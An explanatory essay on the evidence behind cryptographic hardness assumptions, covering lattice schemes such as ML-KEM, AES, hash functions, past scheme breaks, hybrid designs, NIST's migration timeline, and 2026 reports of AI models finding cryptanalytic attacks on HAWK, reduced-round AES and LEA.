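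Better circuits can also reduce the computation needed on the same hardware. Sharma and Lau noticed that Gidney's circuit looks up a separate table for each small prime, using the same address every time, so one lookup can serve several primes. With this and other changes, their circuit needs 46% fewer Toffoli gates than the best version of Gidney's with the same number of logical qubits. They developed the circuits with help from Anthropic's Claude. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses language models to guide a search for circuits and reports needing fewer than a billion Toffoli gates.

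Quantum computers would probably break elliptic curves before RSA, although elliptic curves are harder for ordinary computers to break. Babbush and colleagues' attack on a 256-bit curve uses at most 90 million Toffoli gates, about a seventieth as many as Gidney's attack on RSA-2048. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets others check that circuits of this size exist without seeing them. Nobody can run any of these attacks yet. Cain and colleagues say the most advanced quantum processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits.

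### Lattices and equations with errors

The main replacement for RSA and elliptic curves is based on *Learning with Errors* (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is *x* = 4 and *y* = 7, with all arithmetic modulo 23.

| Left-hand side | True value | Error | Published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5*x* + 11*y* | 5 | +1 | 6 |
| 14*x* + 3*y* | 8 | −1 | 7 |
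| 9*x* + 16*y* | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret from any two of these equations. With them, solving the first two gives *x* = 13, *y* = 3, which is far from the secret. Only (4, 7) fits all three equations to within 1. An attacker can check every pair here, but real schemes have hundreds of unknowns.

To encrypt a bit with these equations, the sender adds up a random selection of them. For example, the first and third add up to 14*x* + 4*y* ≈ 16. To send a 0, the sender publishes this sum unchanged. To send a 1, they first add 11, about half of 23, to the right-hand side, which becomes 27, or 4 modulo 23. The receiver puts the secret into the left-hand side and gets 15. The published 4 differs from 15 by 12 modulo 23, close to half of 23, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the published number would be 16, and the difference would be only 1.

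A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The right-hand sides that could occur without errors form a lattice, so finding the secret amounts to finding the lattice point nearest to the published values. Attackers look for a set of short vectors that generate the lattice, which makes the nearest point easier to find. The hardest part is finding very short vectors in smaller lattices. For a lattice of dimension *d*, the best methods took about 2^(0.415*d*) steps in 2008 and about 2^(0.292*d*) in 2016. At dimension 400, the number of steps fell from about 2^166 to about 2^117.

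Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, proved that a program that solves random instances would help a quantum computer find fairly short vectors in *every* lattice of a matching dimension. The reduction works roughly like this:

1. Take any lattice and generate random points from it that are spread far apart, which is easy.
2. Use these points to turn a nearest-point question about a related lattice into random equations with errors, and solve them with the LWE program.
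3. Use the answers in a quantum computation that generates new points of the original lattice, closer to the origin than before.
4. Repeat until the points are short.

So if random LWE instances are easy, no lattice is hard in this sense. Without this result, cryptographers' way of generating instances might turn out to produce easy ones, as happens with knapsack problems. In 2009, Chris Peikert gave a version of the proof that doesn't need a quantum computer but requires much larger numbers. Regev's proof doesn't base cryptography on P ≠ NP, because it concerns finding vectors within a certain factor of the shortest, and that approximate problem is probably not among the hardest in NP.

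Plain LWE needs large keys, so ML-KEM, the lattice scheme that NIST standardized in 2024 for agreeing on keys, reuses coefficients. In a tiny version, the pair (5, 11) would give two equations, one with 5*x* − 11*y* and the other with 11*x* + 5*y*. ML-KEM gets 256 equations from each set of 256 coefficients. Its medium-sized public key is 1,184 bytes, while the corresponding key in FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, is 15,632 bytes. However, ML-KEM's security also depends on the assumption that attackers can't make much use of the repeated coefficients. Worst-case proofs exist for these *structured lattices* too, but they rely on the hardness of problems on lattices with the same kind of structure, rather than on lattices in general.

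### AES and hash functions

No reduction connects AES to a simpler mathematical problem, so its users directly assume that nobody can distinguish AES under a random key from a random rearrangement of all 128-bit blocks.

AES-128 encrypts each block in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, mixes the bytes together, and XORs in bits derived from the key. The designers proved that this defeats the simplest form of *differential* attack, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of blocks that differ in a chosen way and looks for a predictable difference in the output, but the proof doesn't cover other kinds of attack. A given change to one byte produces a given change in the table's output with probability at most 2^−6. The mixing guarantees that over any four rounds, at least 25 table lookups receive changed bytes. If the lookups behave independently, any one path of changes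 has probability at most 2^−150, too low to show up even if the attacker encrypts all 2^128 blocks.

The best-known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128, published by Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger in 2011, takes about 2^126.1 steps. It still tests every key, but shares parts of the calculation among keys, which makes it nearly four times faster than testing each key separately. Later refinements saved only a little more. Attacks that do much better than testing every key reach only seven of the ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. Researchers reduced the work for a seven-round attack from about 2^120 steps in 2000 to about 2^99 by 2013.

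Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, note that two decades of work have produced no practical attack on full AES. They rate AES-128 at 64 bits of security against quantum computers because Grover's search needs only about 2^64 steps to find the key. This rating overstates the threat because the steps must run one after another. A quantum computer that evaluated AES a million times a second would need more than 400,000 years, and a million such computers together would be only a thousand times faster.

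The evidence for hash functions is of the same kind. SHA-256 turns a message of any length into 256 bits, and users need *collisions*, pairs of messages with the same hash, to be infeasible to find. Trying about 2^128 messages will find a collision by chance. SHA-256 has 64 steps, and in 2024 researchers produced an actual collision for a version with 31.

### Is a reduction better evidence than failed attacks?

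Reductions can lose a lot of efficiency, which weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose a reduction has to run the attacker's program 2^30 times, and the underlying problem takes 2^140 steps. The theorem then guarantees only that the attack takes at least 2^110 steps. Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog that ML-KEM's official documentation mentions a loss of this kind between LWE with repeated coefficients and the scheme itself, without giving its size. He had already exploited such a gap in FrodoKEM. If users sent 2^40 ciphertexts to one key of the smallest version, a large but feasible attack could decrypt one of them, which contradicted an official security claim. The designers then revised the scheme.

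Regev-style proofs lose even more. ML-KEM's largest version has dimension 1,024, and the cr.yp.to blog reports that a careful 2023 proof by Joel Gärtner doesn't work even at dimension 10,000. An earlier claim that 1,460 was enough was based on confusing two lattice problems. The worst-case theorem therefore gives no guarantee at the sizes people use. It does show that random LWE has no general weakness that would make it easy at large sizes while other lattice problems stay hard.

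Bernstein's third criticism concerns the attacks. A 2010 paper claimed that breaking LWE in dimension 256 took about 2^150 operations, and a series of small improvements has since greatly reduced that number. Two papers in late 2025 each claimed to save a few more bits, and another in February 2026 claimed to save a few by exploiting the repeated coefficients in ML-KEM.

The defender of ML-KEM quoted on the cr.yp.to blog wrote in June 2026 that they saw no severe risk, arguing that no known attack on ML-KEM's structure beats general lattice methods at these sizes, and that ML-KEM has a worst-case proof, which RSA and elliptic curves lack. The February paper, if right, contradicts the first claim, though only by a few bits. The second claim doesn't account for the argument with *Q* + *rG*, which works at full size on a real elliptic curve. But that argument shows only that all keys on a curve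 are about equally hard to break, and they could all be easy.

ML-KEM's designers handled the steady improvements in attacks better, by allowing for them. In 2021 they estimated that breaking the smallest version would take about 2^151 basic operations, compared with 2^143 for AES-128, but acknowledged that the ML-KEM figure could be anywhere from 2^135 to 2^165. Most web connections that use ML-KEM use the next size up, which has a larger security margin. Losing a few bits of security a year would not make an attack practical for a long time, but a fundamentally better lattice algorithm could make one practical sooner.

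Failed attacks are stronger evidence for AES than for lattice schemes, because the best attack on full AES has barely improved since 2011, while attacks on lattice schemes were still improving in 2026. However, AES has no reduction behind it, and lattice schemes have the more impressive theorems.

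## How have hardness assumptions failed before, and how do designers prepare for it?

The main evidence that cryptography based on AES, elliptic curves and lattices is secure is that many people have attacked it for years without success. Cryptographers had the same kind of evidence for other schemes that were broken four to 22 years after they were introduced.

| Scheme | Proposed | Broken | Age | Cost of the attack |
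|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle–Hellman knapsacks (encryption) | 1978 | 1982 | 4 years | Polynomial time; about an hour on a supercomputer for a strengthened version in 1984 |
| MD5 (hash function) | 1992 | 2004 | 12 years | About an hour on a large IBM server |
| SHA-1 (hash function) | 1995 | 2017 | 22 years | About 2^63 hash computations |
| Rainbow (signatures) | 2005 | 2022 | 17 years | 53 hours on a laptop |
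| SIKE (key agreement) | 2011 | 2022 | 11 years | 62 minutes on one processor core |

### Knapsacks in disguise

Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built one of the first public-key ciphers on the knapsack problem. The key's owner starts with an easy list, in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. Multiplying each number by 10 modulo 31 gives the public list 20, 30, 8, 16. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and gets 44. The owner multiplies 44 by 28 modulo 31, which undoes the multiplication by 10 and gives 23. Working down from the largest number in the easy list, the owner finds that 23 is 14 + 7 + 2.

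Adi Shamir found a way to undo the disguise without solving the general knapsack problem that an attacker seems to face, which is among the hardest in NP. Multiplying the public numbers by 28/31 gives about 18.06, 27.10, 7.23 and 14.45. The first two are just above whole numbers because 2 and 3 are small compared with 31. At the size Merkle and Hellman recommended, the first result is above a whole number by only about 2^−100. Very few fractions bring several public numbers that close to whole numbers at once, and Shamir showed how to find one in polynomial time. Any fraction that produces an easy list will decrypt messages, so the attacker doesn't need to find the owner's.

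Repeating the disguise helped only until 1984, when Ernest Brickell broke a version with 40 rounds of multiplication. Merkle and Hellman had assumed that the knapsack problem was as hard for their disguised lists as for any others. That assumption failed, although the general problem is still as hard as it was in 1978.

### Two hash functions that wore out

MD5 produces 128-bit hashes, so finding a collision should take about 2^64 trials. In 1996, Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its inner function and advised people to stop using MD5. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found collisions in the full MD5, using pairs of messages whose differences cancel out inside the function.

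Certificate authorities, which vouch for the public keys of websites, were still using MD5 in 2008. That year researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to prepare two certificates with the same hash. An authority signed one, which was for an ordinary website, but the signature was also valid for the other, which let the researchers impersonate any secure site. In 2012 analysts discovered that the Flame spyware had used a similar collision to pass itself off as Microsoft software.

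SHA-1 weakened more gradually. Its hashes are 160 bits long, so finding a collision should take 2^80 trials. In 2005, Wang's team described an attack that takes 2^69, and in 2017 researchers produced an actual collision with about 2^63. SHA-1 users therefore had 12 years' notice, and many took most of that time to replace it.

### How published points broke SIKE

Rainbow and SIKE failed with much less warning. Both had reached the late rounds of NIST's post-quantum competition.

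A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a solution that matches the message's hash. Its designers had added a second layer to an older scheme, *unbalanced oil and vinegar*, to make it more efficient. Ward Beullens narrowed Rainbow's security margin in 2020. In February 2022 he found that the layers let an attacker guess a useful vector with about a one in 16 chance of success. A correct guess gives 64 extra linear equations about the private key. In the smallest version this leaves 36 of the 100 unknowns, few enough for a laptop to solve for. The older scheme survived, and it and three relatives were among nine candidates that NIST moved to the third round of a new signature competition in May 2026.

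SIKE uses *isogenies*, maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve the addition of points. Bob starts at a public curve, follows a secret chain of small isogenies, and publishes the final curve. Finding a chain between two given curves seems hard even for quantum computers. To agree on a key, Alice has to repeat her chain starting from Bob's curve, but she defined it using two points, *P* and *Q*, on the public curve. So Bob also publishes where his chain sends *P* and *Q*.

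Those two extra points were the weakness. In 1997, the mathematician Ernst Kani proved a theorem about surfaces made by joining two elliptic curves. A chain of maps applied to such a surface normally leads to one that can't be separated into two curves. Kani worked out when the resulting surface can be separated, and the condition involves an isogeny and where it sends certain points. An attacker needed Bob's published points to use the theorem.

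Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru realized in July 2022 that it gives a test for guesses:

1. Guess the next step in Bob's chain. There are about three options.
2. Use the guess and the published points to build a surface and apply the chain of maps.
3. If the result separates into two curves, the guess was right. After a wrong guess, it almost never does.

The smallest version of SIKE has a chain of 137 steps, so an attacker needs a few hundred tests instead of about 3^137. The attack came 25 days after NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round. There had been a warning in 2017, when Christophe Petit used the extra points to attack lopsided versions of the scheme, but the proposed versions had seemed safe.

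Finding an isogeny without extra points still appears hard, and SQIsign, another of the nine signature candidates, depends on that hardness. Keyfactor's *Mathematics* (2026) reports that Benjamin Wesolowski published a faster general method in July 2026, which reduces SQIsign's estimated security margin but does not break it.

Designers can prepare for slow erosion by adding a margin, and erosion usually gives users time to migrate. Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, nevertheless argues that erosion is in a sense the most dangerous kind of failure because it never makes headlines. A margin does little in a collapse, as SIKE showed. Its largest version, which was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES-256, fell in under 21 hours, compared with one hour for the smallest.

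It isn't always clear at first which kind of failure has begun. Keyfactor reports that in August 2026 Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published two results on Classic McEliece, which uses error-correcting codes and descends from a 1978 cipher. The first is a way to distinguish its public keys from random data much faster than any earlier method. The second, if correct, is a way to decrypt messages with a similar amount of computation. Neither is practical, and nobody had confirmed the second when Keyfactor wrote.

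### Two lattice alarms

Claims to have broken a major assumption are more common than actual breaks. Keyfactor's examples include Lior Eldar and Peter Shor's claimed quantum attack on lattice problems in 2016 and Claus Schnorr's 2021 claim to have broken RSA. Other researchers found the flaw in each within weeks.

In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for Learning with Errors, the problem behind most lattice encryption. The algorithm didn't cover the error sizes that ML-KEM uses, but it would have overturned the belief that quantum computers offer little help against lattices. Eight days later, Chen withdrew the claim after Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms* (Zhang, 2025) proposed a replacement for that step. In *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, Apon (2025) replied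 that Zhang's first version could compute the answer only if it was already known, and that a later version was based on a misunderstanding of quantum mechanics.

Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s had led to Shor's factoring algorithm, made a more serious claim on 31 July 2026 in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026). The problem is to find a hidden number *d* from quantum samples. Each sample is an equal superposition of (0, *x*) and (1, *x* + *d* mod *N*), with a fresh random *x*. Measuring a sample directly gives only a random number. Regev proved in 2004 that a fast algorithm for this problem would also find short vectors in lattices.

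Regev also had a method, but it lacked a way to solve knapsack problems with random numbers. The method turns each sample into a random number *y*, called its label, and a qubit whose *phase*, an angle that ordinary measurement doesn't show, has turned by *y*·*d*/*N* of a full circle. It then forms a superposition of all possible selections of labels, adds up the labels in each selection, and measures all but the top bit of the total. The remaining phase difference depends only on the last bit of *d*, but it can't be observed while the qubits still record which labels went into the total. To erase that record, the algorithm has to find which labels add up to a given total, which is the knapsack problem.

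Simon proposed avoiding the knapsack problem by handling the qubits in small groups, measuring them in a different basis, and keeping the groups that come out all zeros. The draft requires roughly *n*^13 samples, where *n* is the number of bits in *N*, so even a correct version would have been far from practical. But first versions of algorithms often improve, and Ivezic (2026), in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, quotes Daniel J. Bernstein's comparison with testing whether a number is prime, where the exponent fell from 12 to 6.

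By 9 August, other cryptographers had found gaps in two of Simon's four lemmas. Six days later Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, showed that fixing the proof wouldn't help, because the algorithm itself can't work. After its early steps, the algorithm would give almost the same result if it used only the top third of each label's bits, and those bits are not enough to find *d*. For example, if *N* is 1,024 and *d* is 300, raising a label by 1 turns the phase by about 105 degrees. Without the label's last few bits, the phase is therefore unknown and the qubit is effectively random.

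Gupte and colleagues proved that Simon's algorithm beats chance at guessing the last bit of *d* by at most a polynomial times 2^(−*n*/3), and published code that lets a computer check the proof. Bernstein (2026) concluded that the algorithm needs at least 2^(*n*/9) computational work for each success. For large *n*, this makes it worse than a method Greg Kuperberg published in 2005.

Simon acknowledged an error in the first draft's third lemma, rewrote the proof, and said in August that he was evaluating the no-go result. Guo and Yang (2026) proved corrected versions of three lemmas in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm*, but the argument still needed a condition that the algorithm doesn't meet. Simon added a response to the no-go result on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day. Ivezic reported on 11 October that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn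 their result.

The August algorithm has therefore been refuted. Any revision has to make much more use of the labels, because the no-go theorem covers a whole class of algorithms that follow Regev's outline. Experts don't seem to have accepted the October version either. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the lattice cryptographer Chris Peikert said in early December that lattices without extra structure now looked *more* secure. He probably wouldn't have said this if he believed Simon's algorithm, which would apply most directly to those lattices.

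### Why a hybrid holds if either half does

A *hybrid* runs two schemes and derives the session key from both results. Web browsers typically pair ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme whose public key adds only 32 bytes to ML-KEM's 1,184.

A reduction shows that anyone who can break the hybrid can break both X25519 and ML-KEM. Suppose you have a program that breaks the hybrid, and you want to break a particular X25519 key. You generate an ML-KEM key pair, combine its public key with the X25519 key, and give the program the combination. Because you have the ML-KEM private key, you can carry out the ML-KEM part correctly, so if the program succeeds, you have broken the X25519 key. With the roles reversed, the same program breaks ML-KEM.

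The two results have to be combined properly, though. XOR is enough against an eavesdropper, but not against an attacker who can also alter messages and learn the keys that result. Say the X25519 part gives 0110 and the ML-KEM part 1010, so that the session key is 1100. An attacker who has broken ML-KEM knows the 1010. She resends the message with a new ML-KEM part that gives 0001, and the receiver derives the key 0110 ⊕ 0001 = 0111. If that key leaks, she XORs it with 0001 to get 0110, and from that the original session key. Designers prevent this by hashing everything together:

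K = H(k₁, k₂, c₁, c₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two results, and c₁ and c₂ are their ciphertexts. Changing either ciphertext now gives an unrelated key. The proof requires *H* to behave like a pseudorandom function as long as either k₁ or k₂ is secret. For signatures, the receiver must require both to be valid, since accepting either one alone would make the pair only as secure as the weaker scheme.

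In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of SIKE and X25519 on live web traffic. Anyone who recorded those connections can now break the SIKE layer of each in about an hour, but still has to break X25519. Hybrids also guard against programming mistakes. Bernstein argues on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that users need secure software as well as secure specifications, and that bugs in new post-quantum software are a reason to keep elliptic curves alongside it.

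Adding X25519 does not help against a quantum attack on lattices, however, because, as Ivezic points out, a machine able to run such an attack could also run Shor's algorithm, which breaks X25519. The remedy is to combine two post-quantum schemes from different areas of mathematics, such as ML-KEM and HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes and which NIST chose as a backup in 2025. If each scheme had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be one in 400. But a single new idea could weaken several kinds of problem at once, so the true chance is probably higher.

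If one-way functions didn't exist, every hybrid would be insecure, however many schemes it combined, because attackers could compute working private keys from its public keys. Hybrid key agreement would also fail in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but strangers can't agree on a secret key in public.

### Signatures that need only a good hash function

Hash-based signatures extend Lamport's one-time scheme. They assume that one-way functions exist, which is the weakest assumption any signature scheme can have. The remaining risk is that the particular hash function chosen is insecure.

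A well-designed hash-based scheme is secure as long as it is hard to find an input with a *given* hash, or to solve a closely related problem. This is a much weaker assumption than that nobody can find collisions. Anyone with a laptop can now find MD5 collisions in seconds, yet the best published method for finding an input with a given MD5 hash still takes about 2^123 steps.

To sign many messages, the signer generates many one-time keys and hashes them in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which is the public key. This forms a tree, and each signature includes the hashes needed to connect its one-time key to the public key. LMS works this way. A tree with 20 levels has about a million one-time keys, and with 24-byte hashes the connecting path takes up 480 bytes. But an LMS signer must never use a one-time key twice, and a server restored from an old backup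 could do so, which could let an attacker forge signatures. SLH-DSA avoids this by arranging trees in layers and choosing from so many keys that the signer doesn't need to remember which ones it has used.

SLH-DSA's signatures are large and slow to make, as figures from Cloudflare's *より良いポスト量子署名アルゴリズムが待っている理由* show. The times are multiples of ML-DSA's.

| Scheme | Basis | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time | Checking time |
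|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curve | 32 | 64 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattice | 1,312 | 2,420 | 1 | 1 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 | 14,000 | 40 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | Hash function | 32 | 17,088 | 720 | 110 |
| LMS, 20 levels | Hash function | 48 | 1,112 | 2.9 | 8.4 |

In *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"* (Heiser, 2025), a mailing-list discussion, Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare calls SLH-DSA "a very conservative choice" for anyone who can accept its size and speed. These are acceptable for a software company that signs one update a month, but not for a web server that signs thousands of connections a second. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft of further SLH-DSA versions for limited use. Cloudflare's table includes one with 3,856-byte signatures, for keys that sign fewer than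 about 17 million times, but signing takes seven million times as long as with ML-DSA.

### Replacing algorithms, and the traffic that can't wait

Since nobody can predict which assumption will fail next, designers also try to make algorithms easy to replace, which they call *crypto-agility*. Replacement can be slow even when a better algorithm is available. SHA-1 had been available for nine years when MD5 was broken, yet some certificate authorities kept signing with MD5 for years afterwards. Before an organization can replace an algorithm, it has to find every place where it uses it. The ability to switch can also be a weakness, because an attacker may trick both ends of a connection into choosing an old scheme.

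Some equipment can't switch algorithms. For example, a chip that checks software updates may have its signature scheme fixed in hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA, in a December 2026 advisory, asked for quantum-resistant protection in new devices from the start to avoid costly hardware replacement.

Replacing an algorithm can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded, and the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to decrypt later. If a hospital upgrades in 2035, a medical record it sent in 2034 that has to stay private for 30 years depends on elliptic curves until 2064. Signatures are less urgent, because a forger in 2064 can't impersonate a website in 2034. This is one reason to upgrade key agreement before signatures. Cloudflare reports that most of the traffic it handles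 already uses ML-KEM for key agreement.

NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. It is preparing standards for HQC and for FN-DSA, a lattice scheme with shorter signatures. Newer signature candidates are less settled. One of them, HAWK, was withdrawn by its designers in 2026 after an AI system found a serious weakness.

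On 27 October 2026, NIST finalized its plan to retire RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) and MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* give the main dates, and the table adds those for US national security systems and Britain.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
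| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 31 December 2030 | The most sensitive US federal systems must use post-quantum key agreement |
| After 2030 | NIST *deprecates* the old public-key algorithms, so users continue at their own risk |
| 1 January 2031 | Britain's NCSC wants organizations to have finished their highest-priority changes |
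| 31 December 2031 | The most sensitive US federal systems must use post-quantum signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST no longer allows the old algorithms to protect data; the NCSC's target for large organizations to finish is also 2035 |

The Free Press Journal reports that an executive order moved the whole federal deadline to 2030, but according to both accounts of NIST's final plan, the earlier dates apply only to priority systems. Secret-key algorithms with at least 128 bits of security, including AES-128, remain approved.

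Governments disagree about hybrids. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* says NIST allows them, though they require more computation. According to Ivezic, the French and German agencies strongly encourage them, while the NSA doesn't require them and relies on the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. The NSA's choice provides a wide margin against gradually improving attacks, but both schemes depend on structured lattice problems, so a single breakthrough on those problems could break both.

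After Anthropic published its lattice results in November 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of independent cryptographers, recommended several of these defences together. It advised users to choose the highest security level their application allows, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and build systems whose parts they can replace quickly, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). It also urged them not to delay replacing the old schemes because, as The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports, a quantum computer could break those schemes with far fewer resources than the new attack on lattices would need.

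## What have AI systems found when set to attack cryptography?

AI systems found several new attacks in 2026, but none of them breaks a cryptosystem in use. The most damaging roughly halved the security of HAWK, a candidate in NIST's signature competition. The November results that prompted the review group's advice concern the kind of lattice behind ML-KEM, but the attack is far too slow at the sizes people use. OpenAI and Anthropic each claim that an AI model has disproved a well-known hypothesis about how hard 3-SAT is.

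### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

An Anthropic researcher set the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, which had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found a much faster way to recover private keys. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage charges.

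HAWK hides an ordinary square grid in hundreds of dimensions. In a two-dimensional version, the public key describes the grid by two arrows, *u* and *v*, but gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 34, and their dot product, 13, which fixes the angle between them. The arrows are long and almost parallel. The private key is the pair of combinations 3*u* − *v* and 2*v* − 5*u*, which both have length 1 and meet at a right angle. (The squared length of the first is 9 × 5 − 6 × 13 + 34 = 1.) With these as axes, the owner can easily find grid points close to a given target, which is roughly what signing a message involves. An attacker can find the axes by trial and error in two dimensions, but the search becomes very long in hundreds.

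A *symmetry* of the grid, or automorphism, is a rotation or reflection that moves every grid point onto a grid point. Turning the grid by 180 degrees is a symmetry of every lattice, so it reveals nothing. A reflection that reverses one axis and leaves the others unchanged would reveal that axis. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could attack HAWK. They didn't know whether finding one was feasible, but Mythos found one.

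The symmetry speeds up the search for the private key. For HAWK-256, a small version, it cut the expected number of steps from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, the search would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger versions remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain the security it lost, and its small size was much of its appeal. It has since left the competition. The attack doesn't apply to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or the other signature candidates.

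The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. He or she mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

The attack also came with code that recovers keys, so anyone can check that it works. That makes it the strongest evidence so far that an AI system can find a serious flaw that human reviewers missed. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can find such flaws in older schemes like RSA or AES, because far fewer people had studied HAWK.

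### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result is a faster attack on AES-128 cut down from ten rounds to seven. The best attack of 2013 took about 2^99 steps. Anthropic says the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, depending on how the work is measured. Starting from 2^99 steps, that comes to about 2^90.

Both are *meet-in-the-middle* attacks. The attacker first stores a huge table of patterns that the middle rounds of the cipher could produce. The attacker then guesses some key bits, uses them to work inwards from known plaintexts and ciphertexts, and looks up the resulting pattern in the table. A match suggests that the guess is right. One stage of the earlier attack also had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity and look up each result separately.

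Mythos removed this extra guess with a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values. As a simpler example, suppose a cipher adds the same unknown number to each entry of the list 3, 7, 12. The attacker would have to guess the number to look up the list, but the gaps between the entries are always 4 and 5, so the attacker can look those up instead. The model's fingerprint, which it named the "Möbius Bridge", uses more elaborate algebra and takes longer to compute. Other optimizations offset most of the extra time.

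Nobody could carry out this attack, because the attacker would have to choose 2^105 plaintexts and get them all encrypted under the same key. A device that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would take about 1.3 trillion years. The attack also doesn't reach an eighth round, so full AES keeps its margin of three rounds.

The model needed some pushing to get this far. In its early runs, it reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model then reorganized its search to look for new ideas, and improved an attack on six rounds of the cipher. The researcher asked for seven, and over the next three days sent only three more substantive prompts, all telling it to keep looking for something worth publishing. By the end, the model had written a billion tokens (word fragments).

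Mythos took a week to find the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Nobody can test an attack of 2^90 steps by running it, so the claimed speed-up depends on an analysis on paper.

### Other ciphers, and what a list of successes leaves out

Mythos also attacked LEA, a 24-round cipher for small, low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. Mythos's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, about 17 gigabytes of data, and Anthropic says it takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The researchers can pick a random key and watch the attack recover it, so they are much more confident in this result than in the one on AES. When they announced the result in July, they had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover or whether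 the attack extends to 14 rounds.

Another attack recovers keys from Serpent, an older block cipher, when it is reduced to six of its 32 rounds; earlier methods needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts to do this. The model improved existing attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten.

The results on LEA and Serpent show that a cut-down cipher can go from safe in practice to broken within an hour, but the full ciphers are not necessarily close to breaking. Each round mixes the data further, so attacks usually become much harder with each added round, and LEA still has 11 rounds to spare. Designers include spare rounds because they expect attacks on the shorter versions to improve.

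Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found, which makes it hard to judge how often such searches succeed. A model that breaks two schemes out of three is a much greater threat than one that breaks two out of 200. *CryptanalysisBench*, a collection of ciphers that Anthropic built with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, could help because it lets outsiders test different models on the same targets.

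Anthropic claims that within a year, language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. Mythos had earlier found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, but those were not weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 16 November, Anthropic sent results on lattices to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Two weeks later, the group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). According to the assessment, the main claim is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. These include some versions of Learning with Errors that reuse coefficients, the kind of problem ML-KEM is based on.

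Two numbers describe the size of such a lattice. The *degree*, *n*, is the number of coefficients in each structured block. In the tiny example given earlier, the pair (5, 11) produced two equations, so *n* was 2. In ML-KEM it is 256. The *rank*, *k*, is the number of blocks. CIRG gives the running time, apart from polynomial factors, as

n^(p(k) × log n)

where *p* is some polynomial. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, the exponent grows only as fast as log *n*. That is slower than any polynomial-time algorithm could match from above, but much faster than an exponential one. To see the difference, compare an attack that takes 2^(*n*/4) steps with one that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*). At *n* = 256 both take 2^64 steps. At *n* = 4,096 the exponential attack takes 2^1,024 steps and the quasi-polynomial one only 2^144.

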